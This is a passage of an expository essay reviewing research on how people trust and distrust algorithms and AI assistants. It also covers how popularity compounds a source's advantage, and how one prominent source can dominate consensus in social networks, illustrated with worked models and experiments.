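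Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake. In the rule above, *d* would be larger for algorithms. If people use *d* = 3*u* for an algorithm that is right 90% of the time and *d* = *u* for a human who is right 80% of the time, their trust settles at 0.75 for the algorithm and 0.80 for the human.

But the table also fits a simpler explanation, in which people expected too much of the model and corrected their view when they saw its results. They expected less of themselves, so they had less to correct. This doesn't explain their choices, though, which didn't depend on trust alone. Across the studies, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human bet on the human, especially if they had seen the model perform.

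### Algorithm appreciation

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, seemed to find the opposite. They gave all participants the same advice but told some it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. They then measured how far participants moved towards the advice, as a share of the distance between it and their first answer. Someone who first guesses 150 pounds, hears 163 and changes her answer to 156 has moved 6 of the 13 pounds, so she gave the advice a weight of 0.46.

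| Task | People | Weight on "algorithm" | Weight on "people" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a man's weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Predict songs' places in the charts | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predict romantic attraction | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

In another experiment, 39 of 52 people who could pick their adviser chose the algorithm over another participant. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the outcome of the attraction task, and the researchers wrongly expected people to give more weight to the human advice.

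Both findings can be true because the two teams studied people at different stages of experience with the algorithm. Logg and colleagues' participants hadn't seen it make a mistake. Dietvorst and colleagues' control groups hadn't either, and Logg and colleagues point out that these groups also chose the algorithm more often than the human. People can start with high trust in an algorithm and then lose much of it when they see its errors.

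Logg and colleagues found that people's preference for algorithms weakened when they had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. The preference was also weaker among people with expertise in forecasting. National security professionals relied less on the algorithm's advice than ordinary participants did, which made their answers less accurate.

### Evidence from the age of language models

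Both teams used simple statistical tools, such as an average of other people's guesses. Two large reviews have since combined hundreds of comparisons between AI and humans, measuring preferences in standard deviations. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) examined 440 results from 76,142 people and found a slight average aversion to AI of 0.21. They argue that this resistance depends strongly on context, is changing rapidly and often results from how researchers study it.

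*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) covers 442 results from 163 studies and explains some of that variation. People preferred AI (effect size 0.27) if they thought it was more capable than humans at the task and saw no need for personal treatment. Otherwise they preferred humans (effect size 0.50). According to MIT Sloan, people tend to prefer AI for tasks such as predicting a product's sales and estimating a painting's age.

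A meta-analysis of generative AI, described in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, found that people generally preferred human advice when deciding whether to follow it, but had no preference when only judging its content. *Interaction Context is Key* (2025) combined 32 experiments on ways to reduce aversion to algorithms and found a modest average effect of 0.23.

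These averages describe whom people prefer, not how they react to errors. Jones and colleagues' results with language models fit the older pattern of reactions, since reliance started high and fell only after evidence of mistakes. Outside the laboratory, the fall may be smaller. In a survey reported in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49% of participants said their experience of made-up answers hadn't changed their trust in language models, 20% reported a minor decrease and 31% a significant loss. Some in the last group hadn't known about hallucinations until the survey showed them an example, so they had probably been trusting answers with errors they couldn't see. Another participant had become suspicious but didn't use ChatGPT any less.

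*Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of economic experiments since 2020, concludes that people have no general tendency to trust or distrust AI. They underuse some helpful systems and rely too much on some poor ones. The formula above allows for both, depending on how many errors people notice.

### What an error says about other tasks

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tested how trust in an AI assistant carries over from one task to another. Its 240 participants worked with a simulated assistant on three tasks in random order, with ten questions in each. The assistant was right on 30% of the grammar questions, 60% of the travel plans and 90% of the questions about pictures. After each question, participants saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the assistant would get the next one right.

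Participants who ended one task with trust 10 points higher began the next with trust about 3 points higher, or 4 by another estimate. By the lower estimate, a user who finishes a task believing the assistant is right 90% of the time would start the next with trust about 18 points higher than a user who finishes believing it is right 30% of the time.

This link could partly reflect trusting people giving high estimates throughout, although the main analysis partly accounted for such differences. The randomly assigned order of the tasks provides better evidence. People started a task with more trust if the assistant had been more accurate on the previous one.

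Biswas and colleagues treat resetting trust completely between tasks as the rational standard. This seems too strict, because the same system answers in both tasks, and carelessness in one is some evidence of carelessness in the other. How much trust should carry over depends on how closely the system's abilities in the two tasks are related, which users rarely know.

Within each task, people changed their estimates too little, on average only about half as much as Bayes' rule required given the weight they put on their starting beliefs. To calculate that weight, the researchers asked people before they started what they would believe after one correct answer and after one error. For example, a user who starts at 70% and says she would move to 73% after a correct answer or 63% after an error is treating her starting belief as worth nine earlier answers. The average combines reactions to errors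 and correct answers, so it doesn't settle whether people overreact to errors in particular.

Transfer can help a dominant general-purpose source. Suppose a user checks an assistant's work on everyday tasks and comes to trust it at 95% instead of 65%. At the rate above, she would trust it about 9 points more on a legal question. If she can't check its legal answers, nothing will correct that extra trust, and a better specialist service with no record on everyday tasks will have to overcome it.

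Distrust can also spread from one system to another. According to Biswas and colleagues, Richardson and colleagues found a "one bad apple" effect, in which poor performance by one algorithm made people less willing to use unrelated ones. Manoli and colleagues found that people who saw one AI behave harmfully extended their distrust to other AI systems more than they did with humans. A user whose usual chatbot makes mistakes may therefore decide that chatbots are unreliable, rather than try a more accurate one.

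### Repairing trust after an error

Most experiments on repairing trust in machines involve robots. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) reviews this research and lists an apology with an explanation among the most effective responses to an error. Detailed explanations work better than vague ones. Users also trust a robot more if it tries to fix its mistake, even imperfectly, than if it does nothing.

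Other reviews are less encouraging about repairing trust. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes mixed results for apologies, denials, promises and explanations. In one set of experiments with repeated failures, none of the four fully restored trust. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) adds that apologies, explanations and promises lose their effect as failures accumulate, and that denying fault can be worse than not attempting repair.

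The evidence is mixed on whether accepting blame is the best way to restore trust after an error. Apologies that accept responsibility restore more trust than denials, but in a robot navigation task, the most effective explanation was that outside factors caused the error. Such an explanation may restore trust without giving users any reason to expect fewer errors.

*Who's Sorry Now* (2025) found that chatbot users generally preferred apologies that explained what had gone wrong, but disagreed about which kind of apology suited a hallucination. Every user got an apology, so the study can't show whether apologizing restores more trust than only correcting the answer.

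A useful explanation helps people see which other answers to doubt. Given one, the user in the previous section who was misled about a new tax rule could have kept asking about older rules. A bare apology lacks this information and can do harm if most errors go unnoticed. Suppose a source is right 60% of the time, a user notices one error in five, and *d* = 3*u* as before. Her trust settles at 0.71, which is already too high. If apologies halve the fall in trust after each error she notices, it settles at 0.83.

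Announcing a new version could change trust more than an apology, because it gives people a reason to disregard the old version's record. That is reasonable if the developer has fixed the fault, but otherwise the record is still good evidence. There is little direct evidence on how people respond to such announcements. The nearest comparison is a robot's promise to do better, and *WSM-Aware HRI* reports that breaking such a promise lowers trust more sharply than failing again after a simpler attempt to repair trust. A new version that repeats an old error might therefore lose more trust than if the developer had not announced an improvement.

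## How popularity brings a source more attention

A user can judge only the sources she has heard of, and she hears more about popular ones. In *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), the sociologist Robert Merton described this pattern among scientists. Drawing on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates, he reported that famous scientists get too much credit for joint papers and for discoveries that lesser-known scientists made at the same time. One chemist said that readers remembered the famous name on a paper and forgot the others. Merton named the effect after a verse in Matthew's Gospel that promises more to those who already have.

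Scientists have too much to read. In one study Merton cites, the average chemist read about half of one percent of the articles in chemistry journals. A familiar name helps readers choose, so Merton suggested that a finding becomes more visible if an eminent scientist presents it. One laureate worried that nobody would read a student's paper without his name on it, but that adding his name would leave the student with too little credit.

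The laureates benefited from this unfairness, so they had little reason to invent it. But interviews can't show how much of their fame came from earlier fame and how much from better work. Merton also cites evidence that American physicists gained more recognition for the quality of their research than for its quantity. Sociologists use the term cumulative advantage for any process in which an early lead makes further gains easier.

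### Sources that improve with use

In Merton's account, fame changes how much attention the work gets without changing the work itself. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) studied products that get better as more people adopt them, a property economists call increasing returns.

Suppose two online encyclopedias, A and B, improve slightly with each new user, because users report errors. Half of new users prefer A's style and half prefer B's, and each values their preferred style as much as the corrections from ten users. People choose the style they prefer until one encyclopedia is 11 users ahead. It is then the better choice even for people who prefer the other's style, so everyone chooses it from then on. If the two kinds of user arrive in random order, this lead takes 121 users on average to develop, and A and B are equally likely to gain it.

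The people in Arthur's model are well informed and choose what is best for themselves, but the outcome can still be poor. Suppose everyone initially values encyclopedia A at 10 and encyclopedia B at 8, and each user adds 1 to A's value but would add 2 to B's. Everyone chooses A, which is worth 110 after 100 users, although B would have been worth 208 if they had all chosen it. A small subsidy for B would no longer help, because the next user is choosing between 110 and 8, and she is right to choose A because it is the better encyclopedia by then.

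A later version of the work, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), adds that people's expectations about what others will choose can make lock-in more likely.

### The Pólya urn

The simplest mathematical model of cumulative advantage is the Pólya urn. It starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this forever. The colours could stand for two equally good newspapers. Each new reader picks an existing reader at random, asks which paper that reader takes, and subscribes to the same one.

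If *k* of the first *n* draws are red, red's share of the balls is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The formula for trust under a uniform belief has the same form. Red's share settles because each new ball is a smaller fraction of the total. The first draw moves red's share from 50% to either 67% or 33%, while the thousandth moves it by at most a tenth of a percentage point.

Unlike a user's trust, which settles on the source's true accuracy, the urn's share settles at a level determined largely by chance in the early draws. According to a theorem in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*, the final share is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. There is therefore a 20% chance that one of the two identical newspapers ends up with more than 90% of the readers. If eight of the first ten new readers choose the red paper, it has only about a 3% chance of ending up with less than half.

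### When accuracy still wins

Now suppose the sources differ in accuracy. Let a source's pull be its current share raised to a power *g*, multiplied by its accuracy, and let new choices divide between the sources in proportion to their pull. If *g* is 0, popularity has no effect. If *g* is 1, a source with twice the share of an equally accurate one has twice the pull, and if *g* is 2, it has four times as much.

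A source with an accuracy of 0.8 has 60% of users, and a rival with an accuracy of 0.9 has 40%. If *g* = 1, the less accurate leader attracts

(0.8 × 0.6) / (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.4) ≈ 57%

of new choices. If *g* = 2, it attracts

(0.8 × 0.6²) / (0.8 × 0.6² + 0.9 × 0.4²) ≈ 67%

If all users choose again every month, the leader's share changes as follows:

| Month | *g* = 1 | *g* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
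| Start | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 57% | 67% |
| 2 | 54% | 78% |
| 3 | 51% | 92% |
| 4 | 48% | 99% |

With *g* = 2, the less accurate source gains users when its share is above 53% and loses them when it is below. The threshold is higher if the leader is less accurate. A leader that was right only half the time would need more than 64%, so it would lose users at 60%. The threshold is also higher when popularity matters less. At *g* = 1.1, a leader with the original accuracy would need about 76%.

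The more accurate source catches up much more slowly if users choose once and never switch. With *g* = 1 and 1,000 users at the start, it doesn't catch up until the total audience has grown to about 31,000.

Jiang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2016) studied this second case in *On the Duration and Intensity of Competitions in Nonlinear Pólya Urn Processes*, with one new user at a time and fixed differences in quality. If *g* is 1 or less, the better source is certain to eventually take a permanent lead. If *g* is above 1, the worse source has some chance of winning, and the winner gets every new user from some point on. When the sources differ in quality, the lead usually changes hands only a few times, but the last change can come very late.

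If *g* is below 1, both sources keep a substantial audience. At *g* = 0.5, the more accurate source in the example settles at 56% and the other at 44%. Equally good sources end up with equal shares, as *Strongly reinforced Pólya urns with graph-based competition* (2014) notes.

The mathematician Rubin explained why the outcome changes at *g* = 1. In this argument, new users arrive at each source at random, at a rate equal to its current number of users raised to the power *g*. When *g* = 1 and a source has *x* users, the average wait for its next user is 1/*x*. The waits 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … add up to infinity, so both sources keep gaining users forever. When *g* = 2, the waits are 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which add up to only about 1.64. One source therefore gains infinitely many users in a finite time, while its rival still has a finite number and never gets another.

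By the same argument, if *g* = 2 and two sources start with one user each, a source that is right 80% of the time has a 44% chance of taking the whole market from one that is right 90% of the time. Even a source that is right only half the time has a 24% chance against the same competitor. If both sources start with 100 users, the 80% source's chance falls from 44% to below 10%, because luck has less effect on the shares of a large audience.

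### The Music Lab experiment

A real market runs only once, so nobody can check whether its leader would win again. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) solved this problem by running several copies of the same market. The 14,341 participants, recruited mainly through a website for teenagers, could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands.

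In each of two experiments, the researchers randomly assigned about 1,400 people to an independent group, who saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others went into eight "worlds" of about 700 people each, where they also saw how many times people in their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, the songs in each world appeared in a single column with the most downloaded at the top.

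People were more likely to listen to songs that were already popular, especially when the songs were listed in order of popularity. *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) reports that participants in the first experiment had about a 20% chance of listening to the most popular song in their group and a 7% chance of listening to one of average popularity. In the second experiment, which listed songs by popularity, the figures were almost 50% and about 5%.

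This made success more unequal. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, is 0 if every song has the same share of downloads and close to 1 if one song has them all. It ranged from 0.28 to 0.42 across the worlds in the first experiment and from 0.45 to 0.56 in the second, compared with 0.19 in the second experiment's independent group.

Success also became less predictable. A song's share of downloads differed more between two worlds than between two random halves of the independent group, although the worlds had the same songs and similar people. The differences between worlds were about 50% larger in the second experiment, but this increase narrowly missed statistical significance.

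A song's appeal limited how much luck could affect its success. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its share of downloads in the independent group. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. When Salganik and Watts averaged each song's rank across the eight worlds, the averages from the two experiments correlated at 0.93. Early choices therefore had a large effect on a song's success in any one world, but much of that effect averaged out over several worlds.

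Quality here means what people like when they choose alone. For an information source, this may differ from accuracy, since readers who never learn the correct answers may prefer a source that shares their bias. Even if the market removed every advantage that sources gained by chance, the less accurate source could still be more popular.

### Whether false popularity lasts

*Leading the Herd Astray* describes a follow-up with 12,207 participants, in which the researchers made unpopular songs appear popular and popular ones unpopular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

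van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, argued that such mistakes usually correct themselves. For an inferior option to keep its lead, the share of new users who choose it must at some point be at least as large as its share of past choices. The less accurate source in the worked example meets this condition when *g* = 2, since a 60% share brings it 67% of new choices. When *g* = 1, it gets only 57% and its lead shrinks.

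When van de Rijt applied this test to six earlier studies, the better options were recovering in all of them. In the music experiments, the better songs were still gaining when the trials ended. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people had to say which of three lines matched another in length, after hearing several others give the same wrong answer. They repeated that answer 37% of the time. If one of the others had answered correctly, the figure fell to 9%, which suggests that a false answer that starts with everyone's support would soon lose it.

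Another of the six studies tested what economists call an information cascade. Groups of 20 or 40 people took turns guessing which of two urns the researchers were drawing balls from. Each person saw one ball and all the earlier guesses. After several identical guesses, a rational person should copy them whatever colour her own ball is, so an early mistake can spread to everyone who follows. But the participants paid too little attention to the earlier guesses for mistakes to last. Relying on their own ball made some of their guesses worse but gave later people more information.

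Earlier experiments were too short to show the whole process, so van de Rijt ran a longer one, and the better option eventually won every trial. But the argument that the better option eventually wins applies only where unpopular options are as easy to find as popular ones and people lose nothing by choosing them. The first condition fails when a search page hides unpopular sources, and the second fails under Arthur's increasing returns, where an option becomes more valuable as more people choose it.

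More recently, *Popularity Feedback Constrains Innovation in Cultural Markets* suggests that popularity can reduce exploration. Gautheron, Marjieh and colleagues had 1,008 people edit simple black-and-white images in 128 separate markets. Each person saw up to 12 recent images, picked one and changed some of its pixels, trying to make an image that later participants would pick. In half the markets, people could also see how often others had picked each image.

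Showing these counts raised the Gini coefficient from 0.61 to 0.69 and made the images less varied. Gautheron and colleagues estimated that the share of choices driven by popularity rose from 5% to 26%, while the share made at random fell from 43% to 26%. The share driven by the images themselves hardly changed, going from 49% to 45%. For most of the experiment, other people rated the images from markets with visible counts as less attractive and less creative, but this difference shrank and may have reversed towards the end.

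Researchers can rarely separate popularity from quality so cleanly outside the laboratory. Professional basketball is a promising place to try because statistics record each player's performance. In March 2026, Biegert, Kühhirt and Van Lancker published a defence in Sociological Science of their earlier finding that past honours bias the selection of NBA All-Stars. McMahan and Shor had disputed the finding, and the disagreement is partly about whether to count only a player's accumulated honours or also the most recent ones.

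### How popularity could help an information source

Popularity can bring an information source more users through its ranking, default placement, usage data and brand. The Music Lab measured only the effect of ranking. Listing songs in order of popularity more than doubled the chance that a participant would listen to the top song, though part of the increase could have come from the switch from a grid to a column layout or from differences between the participants in the two experiments.

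A popular search engine may also earn enough to pay phone makers to make it the default, which brings in users who never compare it with its rivals. None of these experiments included a default. The evidence on brand comes from Merton's interviews, in which a familiar name attracted readers and credit, but nobody measured the size of the effect.

Usage data differ from the other channels because they can make the source more accurate. A search engine or AI assistant may learn from its users' clicks and corrections, as the encyclopedias in the earlier example did. Arthur's model assumes this kind of improvement and derives its consequences, but doesn't measure the improvement itself. In the two-source example, if the leader's larger audience raised its accuracy from 0.8 to 0.95, the leader would attract 61% of new choices even with *g* = 1. It would then keep its lead because it was more accurate,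 although a rival with the same data might have become even better.

### What limits the leader's advantage

Popularity can also make a source worse. Arthur gives the example of hydroelectric power, which becomes more expensive as the best dam sites run out. A doctor with too many patients has less time for each, so some go elsewhere. This limits human experts more than websites, which can serve many more readers at little extra cost.

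A source may also stop improving as more people use it. If error reports stopped improving the encyclopedias once they had enough users, people's tastes in style would matter again and both could survive. Competitors can also both survive when users have different needs. Cotton manufacturers kept using two kinds of spinning machine into the 1920s, partly because one could handle a wider range of cotton.

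Some people avoid whatever is popular, but there is little evidence that many do. Gautheron and colleagues estimated that only about 3% of choices favoured the least popular images, whether or not people saw the counts, although their method could mistake such choices for random ones.

Random choices also help a rival, if there are enough of them. Suppose *g* = 2 and the less accurate source again starts with 60% of users. If a tenth of users choose at random each month, its share still rises to about 95%, leaving the rival with about 5%. If half of them do, its share falls to about 36% and the more accurate source takes the lead.

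People can also use several sources. In a third music experiment, Salganik and Watts recruited 2,930 people, mostly older than the earlier participants. Those who could see download counts listened to an average of 7.2 songs each, compared with 3.5 in the second experiment. They followed popularity in much the same way, and success was about as unequal, but each song's success seemed to vary less between worlds. Salganik and Watts suspect this was because people listened to enough songs to notice the good ones. However, the experiment had only two worlds, and its participants had different musical tastes from the earlier ones.

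## When one prominent source outweighs the crowd

People consult sources and also share what they learn with each other. If a thousand people each know a little about a question, their separate errors can cancel out as they talk. But if they all listen to the same source, they all bring its error into their conversations, and it may remain after their own errors have cancelled out.

### How repeated averaging spreads a belief

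In 1974, the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed a simple model of how people revise their opinions in conversation. Each person starts with an estimate of some quantity. In each round, she replaces it with a weighted average of the latest estimates from the people she listens to, possibly including her own. Her weights add up to one and never change.

It can be rational for someone to average her friends' estimates with her own the first time. If the estimates are independent and their errors follow a normal distribution, Bayes' rule implies that she should weight each by its precision. Her mistake is to keep averaging the same way afterwards, because she hears the same information again through her friends and counts it as new.

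Golub and Jackson (2007), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, showed that this process eventually leads everyone to agree if each person listens to every other, directly or through a chain of people, and at least one person gives some weight to her own estimate. The consensus is a weighted average of the starting estimates, and the weight on each person's estimate is her influence weight.

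One extra round of averaging can't change the final result. A person's influence therefore equals the sum of her listeners' influences, each multiplied by the weight that listener gives her, so she has more influence when influential people listen to her.

Suppose everyone in a crowd gives weight *d* to one source and divides the rest equally among the crowd. The source gives weight *e* to the crowd and the rest to itself. If the source's influence is *s*, the crowd's is 1 − *s*, and the rule gives

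*s* = (1 − *e*)*s* + *d*(1 − *s*), so *s* = *d*/(*d* + *e*)

The crowd's size doesn't affect the final estimate. Suppose the true figure is 100, the crowd's starting estimates average 100, the source starts at 120, and *d* = *e* = 0.1. After one round, the source is at 118 and the crowd averages 102. After two, they are at 116.4 and 103.6. Both converge to 110, so half of the source's initial error remains.

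| Weight the crowd gives the source (*d*) | Weight the source gives the crowd (*e*) | Source's influence | Rounds for the gap to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 50% | 3 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 91% | 6 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 9% | 6 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 50% | 34 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 100% | 7 |

The source's influence depends only on the ratio of *d* to *e*. A source that people barely listen to can still supply half of the consensus if it barely listens to them, although agreement then takes much longer. A source that never listens eventually supplies the whole consensus. Listening to the crowd helps, but the crowd's views already contain some of the source's error. The same problem affects an AI system retrained on beliefs it has shaped.

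### When a large society reaches the truth

Golub and Jackson call a society wise if its consensus gets arbitrarily close to the truth as it grows. They assumed that starting estimates are independent and right on average, and that nobody's is close to perfect. They proved that a society is wise if and only if the largest influence weight shrinks to zero. Otherwise, at least one person's error never averages out.

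The condition is easiest to check when listening is mutual and people weight all their contacts equally. A person's influence is then their number of contacts divided by the sum of everyone's contacts. Suppose 999 people have ten contacts each, including one celebrity they all share. The celebrity's influence is 999/10,989, or about 9%, compared with less than 0.1% for anyone else. It stays near 9% however large the population grows, even though the celebrity listens to everyone equally.

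More generally, a society can't be wise if it has a small prominent group. A group is prominent if everyone outside it gives it some minimum share of their attention, directly or through other people. This result applies when the group stays limited in size as the society grows and the minimum share doesn't shrink towards zero. The source in the worked example is a prominent group of one.

Ruling out prominent groups doesn't guarantee wisdom, so Golub and Jackson identified two conditions that together do. The first, balance, requires that no small group receive vastly more attention than it gives. With *d* = *e* = 0.1 and a crowd of 1,000, the source receives a total weight of 100 and gives out 0.1, an imbalance that grows with the size of the crowd.

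The second condition, dispersion, requires that small groups not confine their attention to a narrow part of society. In a long chain of command, for example, each person might put 80% of her weight on her superior's opinion and 20% on her subordinate's, while the person at the top puts the 80% on her own. Nobody receives much more attention than she gives, and only one other person listens to the leader directly. But each person has four times the influence of the one below, so the leader's opinion makes up 75% of the consensus. Counting a source's direct audience can therefore badly understate its influence.

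If everyone listens only to one person, they all adopt that person's belief after a single round, whether or not it is correct, so a quick consensus is not evidence that a group is wise.

DeGroot's model also assumes that everyone starts with some information. In *Naïve Learning with Uninformed Agents*, Banerjee, Breza and colleagues (2021) studied cases where most people start with none and adopt the first opinion that reaches them. A source's influence then depends mainly on how many people first hear about the subject through it and how well connected those people are. In the worst networks, which they call belief dictatorships, almost all the information in the consensus comes from one person. In simulations on the real social networks of 75 Indian villages, an average of 22% of the initial information was lost when the informed people were scattered at random, and 34% when they were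 close together.

### What careful reasoning can and can't fix

In the worked example, everyone in the crowd hears every starting estimate in the first round. If all the estimates were equally precise, a careful person would average them equally and make no further revisions. In a crowd of 1,000, the source's error of 20 would then move her estimate by only 0.02. But if some estimates never reached her, careful reasoning couldn't recover the information in them.

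*Learning from Neighbors* (Bala and Goyal, 1993) describes people who apply Bayes' rule to the results they see but draw no conclusions from other people's choices. For example, each doctor in an endless row chooses between an old treatment that works for half of patients and a new one that works for either 60% or 40%. The new one actually works for 60%, and every doctor starts out between 50% and 69% sure of this. Each sees her own results, those of the doctors on either side, and those of five famous doctors whom everyone watches. Bala and Goyal call such a group a royal family.

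There is a 1% chance that the new treatment fails on all five famous doctors' first patients. Every doctor then sees those five failures and at most three successes. A doctor who was 60% sure that the new treatment was better is now at most 40% sure. All the doctors switch to the old treatment, whose success rate they already know, so they learn nothing more and never switch back. The new treatment has worked for most patients along the row, but no doctor has seen more than eight results.

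Without the famous doctors, the row would eventually settle on the better treatment. The extra information makes everyone worse off because they all see the same unlucky results, as when a thousand users judge a new source by one published test. Bala and Goyal showed that the society can recover if initial beliefs vary enough. A few doctors who are almost certain that the new treatment is better will keep using it despite poor early results, and their later results will gradually persuade their neighbours.

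*Bayesian Learning in Social Networks* (Acemoglu, Dahleh and colleagues, 2008) examines fully rational people who choose in turn between two options. Each has private evidence and sees the choices of certain people before her. She knows who they are and how likely they were to have seen others' choices. If everyone watches the same few leaders, she allows for that and gives their choices less weight.

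A royal family therefore does much less harm here. Learning fails if a limited group is excessively influential, meaning that an endless number of later people can observe no one else. Without such a group, the chance of a correct choice approaches 100% if private evidence is occasionally very strong. Someone who sees even one earlier person can copy that person's choice unless her own evidence is strong enough to justify a different one, so she is slightly more likely to choose correctly than the person she observed. These improvements accumulate as long as people keep observing recent choices.

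If private evidence has a maximum strength, rational people can fall into an information cascade, in which their own evidence no longer affects their choices. Acemoglu and colleagues proved that learning then fails in many common networks, including one in which everyone sees all earlier choices. It can succeed if some people, at random, decide without seeing anyone else's choice, even if such people become ever rarer, as long as they never stop appearing. Mossel, Sly and Tamuz (2015) showed that a royal family can also prevent learning when private evidence is limited, even among rational people who choose repeatedly and plan ahead.

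Careful reasoning thus removes the errors that come from counting a source twice. It doesn't help people who can see only one source, and it can't supply the information that is missing when nobody runs experiments or acts on their private evidence.

### Do people average naively?

*Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks* (Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri, 2020) reports an experiment with 665 Indian villagers and 350 Mexican university students, who were placed in networks of seven. Participants received a clue about which of two possibilities was true, made a guess, saw their neighbours' guesses and guessed again over several rounds. The researchers designed the networks so that Bayesian reasoners would behave differently from people who followed the majority of their neighbours. Which pattern participants followed differed between the villagers and the students.

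The main test involved close-knit groups whose members each had more links inside the group than outside it. If such a group agrees on a wrong answer, members who follow the majority never change it. When a Bayesian would have changed their guess, the villagers kept the wrong answer 95% of the time and the students 30%. Chandrasekhar and colleagues estimated that 10% of the villagers and 50% of the students were Bayesian, though with standard errors of 13 and 18 percentage points.

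*Learning in Networks* reports an experiment on larger networks, including a "royal family" network that combined local contacts with highly connected celebrities. Participants in this network were more likely than those in the others to sustain a wrong consensus, as DeGroot's model predicts. Participants in a network divided into like-minded communities were more likely to keep disagreeing.

Speaking first can also make someone prominent. *Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning* (Dasaratha and He, 2017) models people who treat each earlier opinion as independent evidence. If everyone hears all earlier opinions, the third speaker counts the first speaker's evidence twice, once directly and once through the second speaker. The fourth counts it four times. From the second speaker onwards, the first speaker's evidence makes up half the weight behind every opinion.

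More connections create more of this double counting. Dasaratha and He tested the prediction in 260 networks of 40 people. Half the networks were sparse, with each person having a 25% chance of seeing any given earlier guess, and half were dense, with a 75% chance. The last eight people in the sparse networks guessed correctly 12.6% more often than people who saw no other guesses. In the dense networks, the gain was only 5.7%. Rational people would have done better than this with the extra information.

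People may reason more carefully in very small groups. Chandrasekhar and colleagues cite one experiment with three-person networks whose results fitted Bayesian reasoning, and another with four-person networks in which people counted the same information more than once. Naive averaging is therefore a reasonable first approximation of how people form opinions in large networks, where few people could trace how an opinion reached them.

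### When the source knows more than the crowd

A prominent source may deserve its influence. A national weather service has better information than most of its audience, and the public would be worse informed if it gave every neighbour's guess as much weight as the forecast. Golub and Jackson make an exception for leaders whose information dominates everyone else's.

The worked example shows how good that information has to be. Let *A* be the variance of the source's starting error and *C* the variance of the error in the crowd's average. If the two errors are independent, the variance of the consensus is

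*s*²*A* + (1 − *s*)²*C*

Without the source, it would be *C*. Substituting *s* = *d*/(*d* + *e*) shows that the source improves the consensus if

*A* < *C*(1 + 2*e*/*d*)

When *d* = *e*, the source's variance must be less than three times that of the crowd's average. If the source never listens, *e* is zero and its variance must be less than that of the crowd's average.

This standard is hard to meet if people's errors are independent. Suppose each person's estimate has a standard error of 20. The average of a crowd of 1,000 then has a standard error of only 0.6, so with *d* = *e* the source's standard error must be below 1.1. With a crowd of ten, it only has to be below 11.

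But people often read the same newspapers and make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two people have a correlation of just 0.1, a crowd of 1,000 is about as accurate as ten independent people. The crowd's average has a standard error of 6.4, and adding a source with a standard error of 5 reduces that to 4.0. The case for relying on a prominent expert is even stronger for technical questions on which most people share a misconception.

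The formula for influence doesn't include accuracy. If the source's standard error later rose from 5 to 30, it would still supply half of the consensus, whose standard error would rise to about 15. The consensus would be more accurate without the source, but the source would keep its influence because the weights are fixed.

### When people learn whom to listen to

Golub and Jackson suggested that a society could learn efficiently if people gradually came to ignore stubborn or insular groups, but they left how people choose the weight they give each other's opinions to later work. The effect of adjusting these weights depends on what people learn from.

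Suppose people see the correct answers to many questions and learn how precise everyone's starting estimates are. If they weight each estimate by its precision, they all use the same weights and reach the best possible consensus in one round. A source ten times as precise as each of 1,000 independent people would have an influence of 10/1,010, or about 1%, instead of half. If the source became less precise, its influence would fall as people updated their records.

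To learn whose information is best, people must track how accurate each person's starting estimate was. By the end of a long discussion everyone gives the same answer, so the final answers can't show who contributed the best information. *Learning from Neighbors about a Changing State* (2018) cites research in which averaging performs poorly because people don't know even roughly how precise their contacts' guesses are.

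In Pescetelli and Yeung's simulations, learning from agreement helped people find accurate advisers when errors were independent, but it led groups with opposite biases to consult mostly their own members. Dispersion rules out this kind of narrow attention. If a shared bias led everyone to raise *d* from 0.1 to 0.2 for a slanted source while *e* stayed at 0.1, the source's influence would rise from 50% to 67%. Social proof, the tendency to treat other people's choices as evidence, could raise that influence further.

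Agreement with the crowd is also a poor test of a source's reliability once discussion has begun. In the worked example, the source starts 20 points from the crowd's average and is only about 2 points away after ten rounds. This makes it seem more reliable, but the gap shrinks both because the source corrects itself and because the crowd moves towards it.

### How one person can shape views of an AI tool

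A prominent person can also affect the reputation of another source. Bu, Melatos and Evans (2025), in *How trust networks shape students' opinions*, simulated students estimating the proficiency of an AI tool, which was set at 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some students used the tool and updated their beliefs about it from their marks, using Bayes' rule. After each assignment, all the students shifted their beliefs towards those of classmates they trusted and away from those of classmates they distrusted.

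In classes of ten students who all trusted each other, everyone reached the correct figure. Those who didn't use the tool settled on that figure sooner than those who did, because they heard an average of their classmates' views instead of reacting to each mark. When the students all distrusted each other, only 16% found the correct figure, and nearly all of those used the tool.

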